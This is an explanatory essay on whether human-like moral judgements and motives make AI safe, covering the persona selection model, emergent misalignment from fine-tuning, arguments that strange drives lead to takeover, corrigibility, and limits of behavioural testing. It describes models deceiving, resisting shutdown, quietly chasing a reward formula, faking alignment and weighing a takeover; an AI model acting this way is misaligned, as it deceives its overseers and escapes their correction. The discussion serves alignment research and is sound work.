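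Li and colleagues then trained models in two ways on the same 251,334 human moral annotations. Response training taught the models to give the judgements people had given. Representational similarity optimisation changed the models' internal representations to fit how people categorise moral cases, without correcting the models' answers.

Response training taught the models the intended judgements, but it left their moral categories largely unchanged and made them more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Changing the models' representations improved their explicit judgements less, but made them more robust at every scale tested, on diverse benchmarks and under different kinds of attack.

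A model that learns only answers might connect "wrong" with the usual ways of describing a harmful act, and so fail to apply the prohibition to a request in an unusual form. If the model's representations depend on what the act is, its representation of the disguised request stays close to that of the plain one, and the prohibition is more likely to cover both.

An earlier experiment by members of the same team, reported in *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (Li, Teng and Wang, 2026), also supports this view. They used a sparse autoencoder to find moral features in Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, then changed the relationships between these features to match human judgements. The altered model won 75% of pairwise comparisons on Flames, a separate set of adversarial test questions, where 50% would mean no difference.

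Of these studies, the matched experiment gives the best evidence that human-like representations cause safer behaviour, because both kinds of training used the same human data. Some doubt remains about why response training did harm. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training even when the new examples are harmless, as the experiments with secure code and unpopular tastes in art suggest. This, rather than their unchanged moral categories, could have made the response-trained models more vulnerable.

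Training on moral answers sometimes helps. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on moral reasoning reduced the average drop that attacks caused in a 27-billion-weight model's ethical scores from 0.162 to 0.031.

The matched experiment supports using representational similarity as a safety check, but counts against using behavioural similarity. The response-trained models learned to judge more like people, but became easier to attack. Someone who compared only the models' answers to plain moral questions would probably have chosen these models over the more robust ones.

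A close match on familiar questions may not extend to slightly different ones. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, made small changes to the wording of 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. Language models' ratings became significantly less similar to people's, although the size of the drop varied by model. The original scenarios were old enough to have appeared in the models' training data, which could have inflated the original agreement.

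Li and colleagues use "safety" to mean resisting attacks by people who want the model to do something harmful. This is much closer to the public's idea of a safe chatbot than naming sketches correctly. But in these tests the harmful aims are the attacker's. A model that recognises harm in any disguise is better at predicting what people would object to, and a model with harmful aims of its own could use that ability to avoid getting caught.

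### The brain as a model of safe behaviour

Some researchers would copy the brain itself as well as people's judgements. Patrick Mineault, Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues made this case in a 2024 research roadmap, *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. They point out that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence and have several properties that developers want. People cope with situations far outside their experience, explore the world without constantly coming to harm, understand what others mean as well as what they literally say, and cooperate. The roadmap attributes these properties to the brain's architecture and the way it learns, and concludes that neuroscience has more to offer AI safety than researchers have so far used.

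Its proposals include building networks that imitate the brain's representations and architecture, fine-tuning models on brain recordings, and using neuroscientists' methods to study the inside of artificial networks. Brain recordings contain much more information than a person's choice of the odd one out, so in principle they could constrain parts of a model's internal workings that similarity judgements don't.

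The part of the case about perception has some experimental support. In 2019 researchers recorded how neurons in the visual cortex of mice responded to thousands of pictures, then trained an image network to represent pictures as similar when the neurons responded to them similarly. The network became better at recognising noisy pictures and somewhat harder to fool with adversarial examples. The experiment shows a causal effect, but the improvement can hardly have come from shared human values, because the neural data came from mice.

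For language, the evidence is largely that model activations match brain recordings from people listening or reading. Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, accepts that these matches can help narrow down theories of how the brain processes language, but argues that they do not identify the mechanism.

This is a particular difficulty for the roadmap, because it attributes human safety to mechanisms and depends on having the right ones. The human systems for seeing and for understanding speech are the easiest to compare with today's networks, but cooperation also depends on what people want. A swindler and an honest person may understand the same sentence in much the same way, and a recording of how they process it might not show which one intends to steal.

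## Whether language models think like people, and whether safety requires it

People can recognise the aims of a swindler as well as those of an honest person. Researchers disagree about whether language models also have aims that people can recognise, and whether models must have such aims to be safe.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a chatbot behaves much like a character from human writing, so its motives should usually look familiar. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect training to produce strange drives, which they think would be fatal in a powerful enough system. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), accepts that the drives may be strange but thinks the systems could be safe anyway.

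### A cast of characters

Much of the text a model learns to predict is written by or about people. To continue a story about two rivals for a promotion, a model has to work out what each of them wants. When Anthropic gave such a story to the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model had one rival betray the other by giving a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues use the term "personas" for the characters that a model learns to portray, including real people, fictional heroes and villains, and the robots of science fiction.

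A base model can already serve as a crude chatbot. Developers give it the start of a transcript in which a user asks questions and an "Assistant" answers helpfully, and the model writes the Assistant's next line. Post-training then adjusts the weights to make these lines more useful and less harmful. According to the persona selection model, this refines the Assistant character, but the model is still writing a character's lines. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, describes the user as talking to a character in a story that the AI generates.

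Marks and colleagues use this idea to explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model broadly hostile. They treat each training example as evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. Competent, honest programmers rarely insert security flaws into other people's code, so the examples suggest that the Assistant is incompetent or dishonest.

In its strictest form, the theory treats fine-tuning as an application of Bayes' rule. If a character would produce one such example with probability $p$, then after $n$ independent examples

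$$P(\text{character}) \propto P(\text{character before training}) \times p^{\,n}$$

Here is a calculation with invented numbers:

| Character | Before training | Chance of adding a flaw unasked | After 1 example | After 3 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 1% | 39% | 0.1% |
| Careless | 9% | 10% | 39% | 7% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 22% | 93% |

Malice is the least likely explanation at first, but after three examples it is by far the most likely. A malicious character would also be hostile in conversations that have nothing to do with code.

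The same calculation explains inoculation prompting, a way to prevent the damage by changing the requests in the training data but not the answers. If the user asks for insecure code, all three characters might supply it 90% of the time, so the proportions stay at 90, 9 and 1. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully, as praise for real bullying would.

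The teaching control in the original insecure-code experiment was an example of inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues later got misaligned answers from such a model, which suggests that inoculation may sometimes hide a trait instead of preventing it.

Other experiments fit the theory. After fine-tuning on outdated names for birds, a model answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and gave the number of US states as 38. Another group trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German, without showing it any German replies. When they prompted the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German.

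In a third case, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning and stopped just before it named a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips". Claude's training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, but it is a common example in writing about AI takeover.

Some evidence comes from inside the models. The Assistant Axis that Lu and colleagues used to keep chatbots in character already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotion is as easy to detect in the activations of base models as in those of models trained to follow instructions, so post-training did not create the ability to represent emotion. Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those added by post-training. If so, researchers will mostly find evidence that favours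 the theory.

### Whether the theory could have failed

A commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* objected that its theory could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most people who write insecure code are simply bad at security, so if the models fine-tuned on insecure code had stayed friendly, the theory's supporters could have said the Assistant had become a well-meaning but careless programmer. The commenter would be more impressed by surprising predictions made in advance.

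This dispute is about the table's column of probabilities. If careless programmers added such flaws as often as malicious ones do, carelessness would remain nine times as likely as malice after any number of examples. A researcher who helped develop the theory replied that the flaws don't look like ordinary carelessness, because they appear in the code for no apparent reason. By one estimate in the same discussion, about a sixth of the examples gave every user of a computer full access to a file, although nobody had requested this. The critic answered that hurried programmers do this all the time, but admitted that the result with the bird names was harder to explain away.

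The critic has a point about the timing. The AI safety researchers whom Betley and colleagues consulted beforehand found the insecure-code results highly surprising, so not many experts were expecting them on the basis of the theory. The theory's defender replied that these results had persuaded many people, and that nobody had gone looking for evidence to fit a finished theory. That answers a charge of cherry-picking well, but an explanation that people adopt because of a result still needs to pass a test on new results.

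*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned assistants only on third-person stories about human characters, and the assistants took on those characters' traits. This result is encouraging, and it suggests that a model uses some of the same representations for the Assistant as for people in stories. However, the Bayesian version of the theory does not obviously predict the change, because a story about somebody else is not direct evidence of what the Assistant is like.

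The theory also has to explain behaviour that no human character would show. Chatbots that are good at advanced mathematics have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and have miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned correctly that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. Attackers can also use gradient descent to find near-gibberish strings that make a model comply with harmful requests, although such strings would not persuade any sensible person.

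Marks and colleagues attribute these failures to the author and not the character. A character in a novel may say that water boils at 50°C because the novelist does not know better. They compare the gibberish strings to getting the novelist drunk. Their explanation seems right for the miscounted letters, since the model probably does not have the correct count. But the same explanation could be given for almost any inhuman behaviour, which makes the theory harder to refute. The distinction also does little to help users, who get the wrong answer either way.

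### Whether anything behind the character has aims

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant's character explains, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the underlying model is like an alien actor that plays the Assistant for as long as this serves its own aims. AI researchers often draw this as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a smiling mask. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims.

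An intermediate possibility is that post-training produces a simple mechanism that chooses which character the model portrays. Suppose a model can portray Alice, whose knowledge goes up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, Bob truthfully says he doesn't know, so the model misleads the user although neither character lies. Checking whether Alice and Bob each judge honesty as people do would not reveal the problem.

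The evidence on these possibilities is mixed. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the chat format, the model continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, as a base model might. If a strong version of the shoggoth view were true, we would expect some sign of the hidden actor there.

But another test did find a preference outside the Assistant's own text. A user's message said that a coin toss would decide between a probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water, and broke off before giving the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, continuing the user's message, wrote the outcome that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. The base model was close to even over 50 versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences apparently affected text that was not the Assistant's. That rules out a perfectly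 neutral simulator, but it doesn't reveal an alien aim, since almost anyone would prefer the probability problem.

Marks and colleagues expect a large increase in post-training to give a model more chance to develop aims outside the character it portrays. Training on tasks without a human equivalent, such as running hundreds of factories from sensor data, might do the same. But each generation of models also learns from text about earlier chatbots, which may keep giving it a character to portray. Marks and colleagues did not notice the theory becoming less useful in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could become much less useful later.

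Others expect the character to change beyond recognition. One commenter thinks that reinforcement learning on long tasks will gradually change the meaning of traits such as honesty until they no longer interfere with success. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the theory for present models but points out that the training data contain no real superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), so a model trained to that level would have to extrapolate. Its values would probably develop differently from ours, because it would be trained on huge numbers of scored problems rather than through anything like human growth and reflection.

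A reader replied that people who became superintelligent would have no example to follow either. Another expected the model to keep the motives that developers had already strengthened, because it would never face a particular moment when it had to guess how a superintelligence behaves. This reader worried more about a character that had only pretended to care and would stop pretending once it had enough power.

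Even if the persona selection model is entirely right, a human-like character may not be safe, because a model learns to portray murderers as well as nurses. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises the related worry that post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, whose values nobody chose.

Some traits that developers want are rare in people. Few human characters are comfortable with being switched off or rewritten, so a close match between a model's answers and people's would be a bad sign on a question such as whether to resist being shut down. For the same reason, Marks and colleagues favour adding stories about admirable AIs to the training text. They cite an experiment in which more descriptions of well-behaved AI in pre-training led to a better-behaved assistant, and more descriptions of malign AI led to a worse one.

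### Strange drives that pass every test

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of a system's actual goals. Like Amodei, they compare training a model to growing a plant. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* explains that biologists can link some genes to traits but could not predict from a person's DNA how that person would behave across many situations. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers know even less about how a model's weights produce its behaviour.

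Their main analogy is with evolution. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explains that a taste for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily because of the foods available to them. That taste differed slightly from a desire for healthy food, but this mattered little until technology created new options, such as Oreos and Doritos. Before then, anyone who compared people's diets with a nutritionist's advice would have found a reassuring match.

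Carlsmith reconstructs the argument as follows. Current methods will give AI systems a mix of strange drives that happened to produce high scores in training. Such a system would most want a world that people would find worthless. A superintelligent system could take over and create the world it wants, so it would. It would not have to hate anyone to do this, just as people don't eat Doritos out of hostility to their genes.

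Soares has argued that training is unlikely to make AI kind in roughly the way that evolution made people kind, though some people hope it will. Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances, but a reputation for honesty could have done that too. Even a mind that adopts other people's aims as its own needs rules for how far to adopt them, how long to stay patient and what counts as cheating. Our rules reflect the details of our evolutionary history, and a mind with different rules might not seem kind to us.

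Empathy might depend on another accident. Soares thinks people probably understand others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, so imagining somebody else's pain is painful. An AI could predict human pain very accurately without feeling any. If it noticed that it was kind only to people it could see, it might remove the inconsistency by no longer being kind to anyone.

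Carlsmith thinks it important that a language model learns what "honest" and "helpful" mean during pre-training, before developers try to make it either. Evolution, by contrast, could not have made our ancestors want to maximise their genetic fitness, because they had no such concept. A model can understand honesty and helpfulness without being motivated by them, but post-training can at least use the concepts. This difference weakens the evolutionary analogy more than it weakens Soares's point about empathy, since a model could learn the concept of pain from books without the shared machinery.

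Carlsmith also complains that pessimists count bizarre behaviour, such as the outbursts of Sydney, the early Bing chatbot, as evidence for their view, but do not count good behaviour in new situations against it. A reader replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had never expected such bad behaviour so early. They would expect good behaviour now, because a system that cares only about its reward will work well for as long as it cannot escape control. The reply is consistent, but it implies that Sydney's outbursts should not have strengthened their case much.

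The step from strange drives to takeover also needs support. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that at least one of these drives is likely to be open-ended, so the system could always do slightly better with more matter and energy. Carlsmith answers that reasons not to take over can outweigh a reason to do so. Suppose success is worth 10 units to an AI and failure is worth −20. With a 50% chance of success, an attempt is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so the AI does better to keep working. With a 90% chance, an attempt is worth 7. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind systems so powerful that success is almost certain, while Carlsmith is mostly concerned with the less powerful systems that would come first.

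According to a review in Lawfare, the book's thesis is unproven because it depends on three questions the book doesn't settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

### Odd on some inputs, or disastrous on the ones that matter

Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that language models have strange motives, but denies that this dooms us. By "human-like" motives he means motives built from human concepts, whether or not any person has those motives. An AI that cared only about making paperclips, and meant by "paperclip" what we mean, would have human-like motives in this sense. So human-like concepts don't guarantee safety, and he asks whether safety requires them.

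His main analogy is with image classifiers. Adversarial examples fool these classifiers but not people, so the classifiers must recognise cats differently from people. Yet they correctly label most new pictures of cats, including many that are unlike their training pictures. Similarly, an AI with strange motives will do something odd on some possible input. To conclude that this leads to catastrophe, one must also show that the AI will behave oddly on inputs it actually meets, and that it will seize power rather than, say, write a useless report.

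Carlsmith imagines an AI motivated by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. If an honest AI would be safe, this one might be too, because the two concepts might also match in the cases that matter. People's ideas of honesty vary, and we still trust friends who would disagree with us about a few far-fetched examples.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths's U-shaped curve partly supports the analogy, since it shows that a network can be both alien and comparatively robust. But even these networks got most of the hardest photographs wrong, and Carlsmith agrees that a system that could do serious harm must meet a far higher standard than an image model. He also grants that alien concepts make behaviour harder to predict. If so, similarity to people is useful evidence of how a model will behave in new cases, though a model can be safe without it.

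How much error in an AI's values is tolerable depends on what the AI is for. Yudkowsky calls an AI a "sovereign" if people trust it to shape the whole future without accepting correction. Carlsmith accepts that a sovereign's values would have to be almost exactly right, because a small mistake could become enormous when a very powerful system pursues it without limit. He also points out that even a sovereign with perfect values would take over. He would rather build AI that safely follows instructions and is corrigible, meaning that it lets people shut it down or change it.

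Such an AI needs to turn down certain actions, and Carlsmith thinks this is more like recognising a cat than like drawing the most cat-like picture possible. A slightly wrong idea of a cat is good enough for recognising one but might produce a very strange drawing. His example is a person who refuses to lie today even if refusing will lead to five lies later. That person isn't trying to minimise lies in the world, and so has no reason to seize power to prevent them.

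His plan has four steps. First, developers get the AI to follow instructions on inputs that give it no chance to do serious harm. Second, they make sure it is not faking. Third, they make sure it will keep following instructions when it could do serious harm. Fourth, they give it instructions that rule out seizing power. Strange motives mostly threaten the second and third steps. Yudkowsky and Soares also think it is better to attempt a corrigible AI first, but they expect the attempt to fail.

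### What happens when a system searches

The analogy with image classifiers is weakest for capable planners, because a planner searches many possible actions for the one that best serves its goal, while a classifier only labels the pictures it is given. When Carlsmith presented the argument in a talk in December 2025, a listener pointed out that anyone who searches for a picture that fools a classifier quickly finds one. An AI that searches hard for good plans could likewise find the unusual cases where its concept of honesty differs from ours.

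Suppose an AI's inner prohibition correctly rejects all but one in a million harmful plans. If the AI considers a single harmful plan, the risk is negligible. If it considers a million, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

A harmful plan that an AI's prohibition fails to recognise does damage only if the AI chooses it, but harmful plans are often effective. For example, an AI told to make as much money as possible would have a reason to prefer a fraud that its prohibition had missed.

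Carlsmith agrees that intense search is a good reason to worry, but replies that a prohibition works as a filter. The AI only has to reject dishonest actions and can then choose among the rest on other grounds. It doesn't have to find the most honest action possible, which might be bizarre. This answers the worry about taking honesty to extremes, but not the one about the fraud, where the AI is searching for profit and the filter is just an obstacle. Carlsmith acknowledges this second problem, known as the nearest unblocked strategy. He thinks developers may be able to block enough of the dangerous strategies, partly because many of the worst are easy to identify in advance, and partly because developers can limit what the AI can do.

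One reader of the essay doubted that current training would make an AI firmly committed to such prohibitions. People often keep to rules because their self-image depends on it, whereas developers mostly reward an AI for results, so its rules would only weakly restrain an underlying planner that works against them. The reader would rather give the planner itself the goal of keeping the people in charge empowered. Carlsmith's defence therefore seems strongest for systems that do limited tasks under supervision and weakest for those that pursue ambitious goals over years, and companies want both kinds.

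Carlsmith thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in a smarter-than-human AI. He hopes that less powerful systems, about as obedient as the chatbots of 2025, could do enough safety research to make this unnecessary.

### Building in human social drives

Byrnes would deliberately build part of human nature into AI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he considers a hypothetical AI, different in kind from today's language models, that learns as the brain does, by reinforcement, and whose programmers can choose what it finds rewarding. Without something like human social drives, he expects this AI to be a ruthless optimiser that lies whenever that helps it get what it wants.

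He proposes starting from two human drives. Sympathy Reward makes a person feel good when a friend is happy and bad when a friend suffers. Approval Reward makes a person feel good when friends and idols think well of them, and he believes it also produces pride, honesty and respect for social norms. He would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights, along with teenage angst and the pursuit of status.

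Sympathy and the desire for approval would each be dangerous alone. An AI with only sympathy might strap everyone to a table and supply them with heroin, since that would maximise pleasure. The desire for approval is supposed to prevent this by making the AI care about what people want as well as how they feel. But an AI that wanted only admiration might brainwash people into admiring it.

Byrnes worries that the AI could extend its sympathy to the wrong things, ignoring people or spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears. He also worries that human decency may partly depend on the risk of getting caught, which a superintelligence would hardly face. He argues that people can want to look good in the eyes of Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom they could brainwash, so part of this motive doesn't seem to depend on real consequences, but also that unchecked power often corrupts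 people.

This proposal accounts for Soares's objection. If kindness depends on particular machinery, a developer who wants kindness has to build that machinery and cannot expect it to appear just because a system behaves well. But nobody has tested the proposal on the kind of system it is meant for, and Byrnes thinks the scenario he is planning for would probably still end in human extinction.

### Where the predictions differ

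The persona selection model, the strange-drives argument and Carlsmith's view can all accommodate most of what chatbots do today. They differ more clearly on what researchers should see as training and capabilities grow. The table draws out these expectations, some of which their holders state only loosely:

| Observation | Persona selection model | Yudkowsky and Soares | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
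| Motives behind harmful behaviour | Familiar ones, such as ambition or resentment | Increasingly, aims that no person would have | Possibly strange, but not necessarily a drive for power |
| Side effects of training on a narrow task | Traits of the sort of person who would act that way | Hard to foresee | Open, but predictable after enough experiments |
| Much more reinforcement learning | The character may persist, or explain less | Strange drives matter more as abilities grow | Instruction-following may hold if each step is small |
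| A real chance to seize power | Depends on the character | A superintelligent system takes it | A well-tested system of moderate ability may refuse it |

Researchers can already study the side effects of narrow training. A commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* suggested inventing two assistants: John, who likes football, Renaissance art and the beach, and Sam, who likes basketball, Dutch painting and the beach. After training a model on documents about both, an experimenter would reward it for liking the beach and see which other tastes it picked up. If the theory is right, those tastes should depend on how much the model had read about each assistant. The theory's critic asked for this kind of advance prediction.

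The motives behind harmful behaviour are harder to establish, because researchers have to infer them from a model's reasoning or activations. Carlsmith wrote in November 2025 that he had seen models deceive people and resist being shut down, but mostly for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task or avoiding retraining that would make them more harmful. He had not seen a model reason that the world it most wanted would be worthless to humans and that it should therefore scheme to take over. Such a case would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view, but the lack of one is evidence against it only to the extent that models were already capable of such a scheme and researchers would have noticed it.

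Nobody can safely test a powerful AI by giving it a real chance to seize power. Researchers can run smaller versions of this test by training a model to refuse one set of harmful options, then seeing whether it refuses quite different ones. Ordinary conversation is much less informative, because all three views predict that a well-trained chatbot will usually answer as a decent person would.

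## Whether the same answers show the same goals

Dean Pomerleau's driving network at first steered much as he did, although he was following the road and it was following the grass. The two rules produce the same steering on a road with grassy edges. They produced different steering at a bridge, where the network swerved and Pomerleau avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel, as Scientific American reports.

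The network had learned a rule that fitted its examples, with no intent to deceive. Many rules fit any set of examples, so a model's agreement with a person doesn't show which rule it has learned.

The same thing happens in modern models. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Researchers investigated with a tool made of two models, one that describes an activation in words and one that tries to rebuild the activation from the description. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that Claude kept representing a guess at the user's native language long before it answered. In one case, "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the user had mentioned vodka.

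The researchers suspected, and later found, faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. A model could reasonably learn from these examples to work out the user's native language and reply in it. For a native English speaker writing in English, this rule gives the same answers as the intended one.

A small experiment in the same article comes closer to showing a goal than replying in a guessed language, which is more of a habit. When a user asked for a random odd number, Claude always gave one. The researchers then added a formula to the developer's instructions that rewarded even numbers, and Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When they changed its activations to represent a penalty instead of a reward, it gave odd numbers more often. One explanation is that Claude partly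 aims for high scores, which usually means doing what the user asks. But it may have taken the formula as an order from the developer, and the researchers warn that its behaviour on this prompt is brittle.

### Arvan's argument

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks no amount of testing can solve this problem. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he compares two rules a model might learn. One is to tell people the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Everything the model did before that date would fit both rules.

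Arvan calls alignment "a fool's errand" because, he argues, no test can establish which rule a model has learned. Users can write any prompt and developers can put a model in any situation, so a test covers only a tiny share of the possibilities. Infinitely many rules agree on everything in the test and differ elsewhere, and some of them are harmful. He applies the same argument to studies of a model's internals, because researchers can only observe those in a limited number of situations.

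If the conclusion is that tests cannot give certainty, it is correct but applies to every prediction. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point in the 1950s with the invented colour "grue", which describes things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, yet nobody expects emeralds found later to be blue. Arvan's date has now passed, but he could make the same argument with a later one.

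Infinitely many harmful rules can still have a small total probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model will eventually start harming people. Half of that chance falls in its first year of use, half of the remainder in the second, and so on. After one year without trouble, the remaining risk is 5/95, or 5.3%. After three years it is 1.4%, even though infinitely many possible dates remain.

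This calculation assumes that when the model would turn depends only on time. If the trigger is power, years of work as a chatbot leave the risk at 10%, just as years of driving past grass would not have revealed the problem with bridges. Arvan points out that no safety test has given a model real power over humanity. This is the strongest part of his case, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that tests are weak evidence about conditions they cannot reproduce.

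The argument also applies to people. An employer cannot distinguish an honest treasurer from one who will stay honest until the sum is large enough to be worth stealing. Arvan accepts the comparison and concludes that models will behave adequately only if society controls them as it controls people, through police, armies and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But a record of obedience is consistent with both "obey the police" and "obey the police until you can safely ignore them". If limited evidence can never justify trust, nobody could know that deterrence was working either, so the argument also counts against Arvan's solution.

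We still have a reason to trust a person more than a model with the same record. Pierre Baldi tells Scientific American that people trust their brains all the time without knowing how they work. But people have a lifetime's experience of their own brains, and thousands of years of history show how others behave when they gain power, often badly. A new kind of model has no such history. When a stranger gives the answers we would give, we already know that the stranger is built much as we are, whereas a model's answers are supposed to show that it resembles us.

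### What a pass is worth

Suppose a developer compares a model with people on 10,000 independent trials and finds no disagreement. If the true rate of disagreement is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. The highest rate that would still give such a clean result 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003$$

The developer can say with 95% confidence that the model disagrees with people in at most about 3 in 10,000 conversations. At that rate, a model that has a million similar conversations a day could still disagree with people in about 300 of them.

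The bound depends on the trials being independent. If the developer wrote 100 scenarios and reworded each one 100 times, and the model treats all the versions of a scenario alike, there are only 100 independent trials and the bound rises to about 3%. The bound also holds only for inputs like those in the test, so a network that passes on 10,000 stretches of grassy road could still swerve at every bridge.

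A second calculation concerns the model as a whole. Suppose 10% of models are unsafe, and that a test of similarity to people passes 95% of safe models and 50% of unsafe ones. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Unsafe | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Of the 905 models that pass, 50 are unsafe, so a pass lowers the risk that a model is unsafe from 10% to about 5.5%. A failure raises it to 53%. A failure is therefore much stronger evidence that a model is unsafe than a pass is that it is safe. If 90% of unsafe models passed, a pass would lower the risk only to 9.5%.

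A second test might help. If half of the remaining unsafe models failed it, and safe models again passed 95% of the time, the risk would fall to 3.0%. But if the 50 unsafe models that passed the first test all passed the second, the risk would rise slightly to 5.8%, because some safe models would have failed. This could easily happen if the second test only asked more questions of the same kind.

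### Trusting a model by its behaviour

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that people need to know how a model behaves, but not how it works. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines they don't understand. Patients who get a pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first, then gradually learn to trust the device.

For Shen, trust always concerns a "contract", which specifies a task, a kind of input and a standard of success. He then asks how much access to a model someone needs in order to judge whether it will fulfil the contract, and distinguishes four levels:

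- At level 0, people don't know that the model exists.
- At level 1, they know about it but can run it only in a limited way.
- At level 2, they can run it as often as they like on any input.
- At level 3, they can also understand its inner workings.

According to Shen, Level 2 is enough because anyone who can run a model on any input can measure how well it fulfils the contract. He thinks it is also necessary for most real problems, because understanding something does not replace testing it. For example, regulators want trials of a drug as well as a theory of why it should work. The computer scientist Donald Knuth warned users about bugs in a program that he had proved correct but had not tried.

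Pomerleau's investigation supports Shen, because it relied on the network's responses and not on its weights. In a similar recent case, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026, *Would this change your answer?*) asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain some computer code. In 26 of 30 attempts, its explanation was that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. The code called the two inputs "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. It had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic. An AI agent found this by editing prompts, and a complete investigation of this kind costs a dollar or two.

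The most impressive evidence for Shen's view comes from medicine. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 facts about each patient. They made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra, which could only request predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. Liu and Yang also gave it the weights of two neural networks without planted flaws, but its descriptions of them became hardly any more accurate.

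But 25 facts about a patient allow far less variety than the prompts people write for a chatbot, and the instructions listed the three kinds of problem GPT-6 Astra should report. GPT-6 Astra also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because the effect was too small. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models. If any report counted as a failure, these models would pass 12.5% of the time instead of the 95% assumed above.

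Shen's argument is weakest where developers can't produce the inputs that matter. He recognises that they must then infer the model's behaviour from other evidence, and that understanding its inner workings can help when data are scarce or the contract is vague. A contract such as "behave well once you have power over people" is vague, and nobody can safely test whether a system meets it. Shen also treats AI as a tool, so he leaves benevolence and integrity out of his account of trust. That makes sense for a pacemaker, but if a system makes plans, knowing its goals may be the best way to predict what it will do in an untested situation.

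### The moral Turing test

*Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000), by Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, discusses a moral version of Alan Turing's test. Turing had proposed judging whether a machine can think by whether its conversation passes for a person's. In the moral version, a judge discusses right and wrong with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which.

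Allen, Varner and Zinser saw that this would reward skill at talking about morality. They considered showing the judge descriptions of what the person and the machine had done instead, but the judge might then recognise the machine because it behaved too well. So they suggested asking the judge which of the two was less moral. The machine would pass as long as the judge did not choose it more often than the person. They also noticed that a machine could pass while occasionally behaving much worse than the person.

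Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz rejected the whole approach in *Against the moral Turing test* (2016). A machine can imitate moral behaviour through deception or poor reasoning, and matching people may mean performing worse than it could. Poor reasoning can go undetected even when the machine isn't trying to deceive anyone. A machine might return a lost wallet because it recognises the owner's claim to it, or because the people in its training examples returned wallets. A judge who reads only that it returned the wallet can't tell which reason it had, and a machine with the second reason might keep a lost phone.

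Arnold and Scheutz prefer verification, in which designers give a system a transparent reasoning process that reliably indicates what it will do. They are right that this would be better evidence than imitation. But verification is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody designed its reasoning process. Developers can only examine what training produced.

### Adding evidence from inside the model

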